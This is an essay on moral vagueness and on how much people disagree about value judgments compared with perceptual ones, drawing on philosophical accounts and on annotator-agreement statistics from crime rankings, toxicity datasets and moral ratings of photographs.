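Moral concepts have borderline cases, as "tall" and "heap" do. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes a fertilised egg that develops in an artificial incubator into a child able to survive on its own. Most people would at some stage give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe that it gains that status in one particular millisecond.

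Philosophers have three main explanations of vagueness, and each has a moral version:

- On a semantic account, people's use of a word leaves open which of several precise boundaries it has.
- On an epistemic account, there is one exact boundary, which nobody can discover. This is Williamson's view of "tall".
- On an ontic account, the world itself has no exact boundary there, so even a perfect language would not supply one.

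In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield argues by elimination that moral vagueness is in the world if robust moral realism is true, that is, if there are moral facts that don't depend on what people think or say. Suppose a neighbouring town calls people bald if they have slightly more hair than our bald people do. The two towns use the word a little differently, and neither is wrong. Now suppose the town permits people to break promises for slightly weaker reasons than we do. A robust realist will say both towns are talking about the same thing, permissibility, and at least one may be mistaken about it. If so, loose use of the word can't explain why permissibility has borderline cases.

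Williamson's explanation is also hard to apply to moral concepts. He holds that people can't know the exact boundary of "tall" because slightly different usage would have moved it without their noticing. If a moral boundary stays the same however people use the word, his explanation doesn't show why they can't know where it is. Ruling out the semantic and epistemic accounts leaves only the ontic one.

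Each step has critics. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the epistemic account, arguing that recent arguments against it fail. Defenders of the semantic account can say that usage may leave a moral word's reference unsettled even if there are moral facts. Pruss (2022) agrees that robust realism rules out most of the standard views. He thinks the only one left is non-classical logic, which he rejects, so he looks for an alternative. A reader who cannot believe that the world itself is vague could also treat Schoenfield's argument as a reason to give up robust realism.

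Giving up realism doesn't remove the puzzle. Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts. They might say that a case is borderline when people's attitudes waver, but people also waver over hard cases that they believe have an answer. *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* argues that expressivism cannot explain vagueness in ethics.

Moral vagueness therefore doesn't separate values from objects, since the same three competing explanations are offered for both. A better sign of a difference is whether people can remove the vagueness by agreeing on a definition. Pruss points out that we could decide to use "bald" differently with no loss, whereas questions about moral obligation are not merely verbal. A parliament can set an exact age of consent, much as people can agree to call a man tall at 1.835 m, but the law doesn't settle whether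 an act was wrong the day before a birthday and acceptable the day after.

### Crimes and spots of light

If value concepts differ from perceptual ones only in degree, one might expect people to disagree more often about values. The best comparisons use the same statistic to measure disagreement about both.

For rankings, a common choice is Kendall's W. If m people each rank n things, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each thing's total rank and the average total, then

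W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Suppose three people rank three crimes. If they all give the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If one of them swaps the two least serious crimes, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, so S is 14 and W falls to 0.78.

*Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (Robinson and Kurzban) reports a study in which people ranked 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment the offender deserved. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) compares the result with those of other studies.

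| What people ranked or compared | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.95 |
| 24 crimes, by deserved punishment | 0.95 |
| Eight travel destinations, by attractiveness | 0.52 |
| Ten leading economics journals, by quality | 0.396 |
| Twenty leading economics journals, by quality | 0.095 |

People agreed about blame roughly as closely as they did about brightness, and far more closely than economists agreed about economics journals. This is strong evidence that people agree on some moral questions.

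People's agreement about the 24 crime descriptions doesn't show how often they disagree about morals in general, because the researchers chose cases likely to produce agreement. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) explain in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* that they built the descriptions only from principles they knew were accepted almost unanimously, such as that hurting someone on purpose is worse than doing so carelessly. In one description, the offender steals a clock radio from a car. They would expect less agreement if he had stolen the ashes of the owner's father instead. Their second study found disagreement over drunk driving, drugs, prostitution and abortion, among other things. People also agreed on the order of the crimes, not on the amount of punishment.

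Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2009), in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism*, argue that a wide range of studies contradicts the claim that people share detailed intuitions about most crimes. Robinson and colleagues reply that they never made that claim, and argued only that people share a core of agreement on theft and violence.

W also depends on how much the items differ. If researchers had used 24 almost identical burglaries, or 24 lamps of almost equal brightness, people would have agreed much less. *Ruddit* (2021), a collection of Reddit comments that people compared for offensiveness, uses disagreement over which of two comments is worse as a sign that they are close together on the scale.

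### Labels for pictures and for comments

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, compared several labelling tasks by asking how often an individual annotator agreed with the majority. They also tried to remove labels that annotators would not stand by if asked again. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p each time, two answers to the same question will differ with probability

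r = 2p(1 − p)

When people rated one group of comments as toxic or not, repeated questions gave r = 29.1%, so p is about 17.6%. The team estimated that if six of ten annotators called such a comment toxic, 54% of the labels were stable votes for "toxic", 28% were stable votes for "not toxic" and 18% were slips or passing doubts.

| Task | Agreement with the majority | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
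| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Object in a tiny photograph (ten categories) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Adult content on a web page (five ratings) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Credibility of an article (three ratings) | 49.1% | 62.6% |

People agreed more about the CIFAR-10H photographs than about adult content, even though the photographs are blurry and had twice as many possible labels. For toxicity, the team used AUROC. A program that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% in an ordinary test, but only about 73% when its answers are compared with individuals' stable opinions.

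These figures support the view that social judgments are more disputed. But the lowest agreement was on credibility, which is at least partly a matter of fact, and that dataset has only 50 articles. The comparison also leaves out easy moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to set fire to an occupied house.

For adult content, the adjustment made almost no difference, which suggests that most of the disagreement was between people with settled opinions. But in the vehicle experiment, people often disagreed with their own earlier answers. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether people give the same answer when asked again, which can help distinguish someone who is unsure from someone with a different standard.

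Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, allows a wider comparison. In the table, the animal figure comes from Luccioni and Rolnick's experts. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects the figures for toxicity and hate speech, and the others come from *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of comments on Icelandic blogs.

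| Judgment | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Disgust in a comment | 0.92 |
| Sympathy in a comment | 0.83 |
| Wild animals in ImageNet | 0.72 |
| Positive, negative or neutral comment | 0.64 |
| Toxic comment on Wikipedia | 0.5 |
| Hate speech | 0.38 |
| Fear in a comment | 0.24 |
| "Mansplaining" in a comment | 0.07 |

The animals score below disgust and well above hate speech on this statistic, so it doesn't separate perceptual judgments from social ones. "Mansplaining" is a thick concept, since it both describes and criticises a man's explanation. But people agreed almost as little about fear, which is not a moral matter.

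An agreement score corrected for chance can be misleadingly low when a category is rare. Suppose that two annotators agree on 95% of comments. If each calls half of them hateful, chance agreement is 50%, and the corrected score is (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9. If each calls only 5% hateful, chance agreement is 90.5%, and the corrected score is about 0.47. Uncorrected percentages can be misleadingly high. Gordon and colleagues mention a study of about 24,000 tweets with 92% agreement, in which 5% of the tweets were marked as hate speech by most annotators but only 1.3% by all of them.

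### Moral ratings of photographs

*The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) lets researchers compare different kinds of ratings of the same photographs. It contains 820,525 ratings of 2,941 photographs from 2,716 people, who rated how pleasant and emotionally arousing each picture was, how moral or immoral its content was, and how relevant it was to five values, such as fairness and care.

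The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variation in single ratings that comes from the pictures rather than from the raters or chance. It was between 0.40 and 0.60 for pleasantness and morality, and below 0.40 for arousal and all five values. People agreed more on whether a picture showed something immoral than on how arousing it was. None of these ratings is a plain perceptual judgment such as "this is a dog", so the study shows only that people do not disagree unusually much about morality compared with their other reactions to pictures.

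Crone and colleagues suggest three reasons why ratings of the same picture may vary. The picture may be ambiguous, for example if two boys could be fighting or playing. A person may be ambivalent, seeing both good and bad in it. Or people may agree about what is happening but judge it differently, which they call divisiveness. More facts could remove the ambiguity about the boys, but perhaps not the divisiveness.

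### Why low agreement proves neither view

Much apparent disagreement about values disappears on inspection, as it does when one person labels a computer mouse and another labels the desk. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators answered several questions about toxic comments and then reviewed their differences. Their answers had matched exactly for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, usually because people interpreted the comment differently. Some of those interpretations may depend on what the writer meant, a fact hidden from the annotators.

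Clearer instructions can also raise agreement. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) found that annotators of toxic language were considerably more consistent when they had specific criteria, but Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a definition of hate speech made little difference. As with ImageNet's slurs, consistent labelling wouldn't show that the definition was right.

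High agreement is stronger evidence of correctness for some concepts than for others. If everyone who understands the word calls something a chair, it is hard to see how they could all be wrong. They could all be wrong about gold, and most people would say the same about justice, since whole societies once accepted slavery. In this respect "just" resembles "gold" more than "chair", as Boyd would expect. But gold differs from justice in having a chemical test that both sides of a dispute can accept.

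### What could settle the dispute

An intermediate position is that value concepts differ from other concepts in what could settle a dispute, not in how often disputes occur. Researchers who collect labels already make a similar distinction. According to *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), annotators can usually resolve disagreements over grammatical labels, but researchers should not necessarily insist on full agreement about offensive language. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes tasks in which acting on a label benefits everyone equally from tasks in which it affects people differently. Everyone benefits when a machine reads a postcode correctly, but removing a joke may please one reader and annoy another.

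Questions about pictures don't separate neatly from questions about values. The survey *Learning from Disagreement* even lists image classification among the "more subjective tasks". The table groups some disputes by what could settle them.

| Dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Do two photographs show the same person? | A record of who was photographed |
| Is a toy gun a gun? | The purpose of the label |
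| Is a half-baked bagel a bagel? | An agreed rule, which may be arbitrary |
| Was a remark cruel? | Facts about what the speaker intended and knew, and sometimes a view of how people should treat each other |
| Should doctors withdraw life support? | Medical facts settle some cases, but there is no agreed test for the rest |

A vote can also end a dispute over a definition or a value in practice, but it leaves the losers in different positions. An astronomer who still calls Pluto a planet is using a different definition, and can say so without disputing the majority's claims about its orbit. The members of Meta's Oversight Board who were outvoted over the Slavic scarf could accept the ruling and still think it unjust in the ordinary sense of the word.

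The strongest objection to the intermediate position is that people can question the purposes behind object labels too. For example, they may ask whether anybody should build a program that sorts faces by race. But that question is about what to do, and the labels can be correct for a purpose that nobody should pursue. Conversely, an outside purpose settles a value judgment such as "good knife". The important difference is therefore between asking what fits a given purpose and asking which purposes to pursue. On this account, the two questions differ in kind, but words differ only in how often they raise the second. "Good" and "cruel" raise it often, "terrier" hardly ever does, and "mother" and "person" fall somewhere between.

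Boyd could reply that people may one day discover which purposes to pursue, in which case the difference is only that ethics has no accepted test yet. Facts have changed moral opinions. Evidence that fish feel pain, for example, has led some people to object to killing methods they used to accept. But this evidence persuades only those who already think an animal's pain matters.

Researchers could test part of this by showing annotators a picture, then giving them every relevant fact, then the purpose of the label, and finally a rule. Facts should settle most disputes over the glass of clear liquid, and the purpose should settle most of those over toy guns. Annotators given a rule would agree on labels for almost anything, so researchers should also ask them whether they think the rule is right. They would probably accept a rule that dough becomes a bagel after ten minutes in the oven. If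 they still objected to a rule about cruelty after applying it without difficulty, that would be better evidence of a difference in kind than any agreement score.
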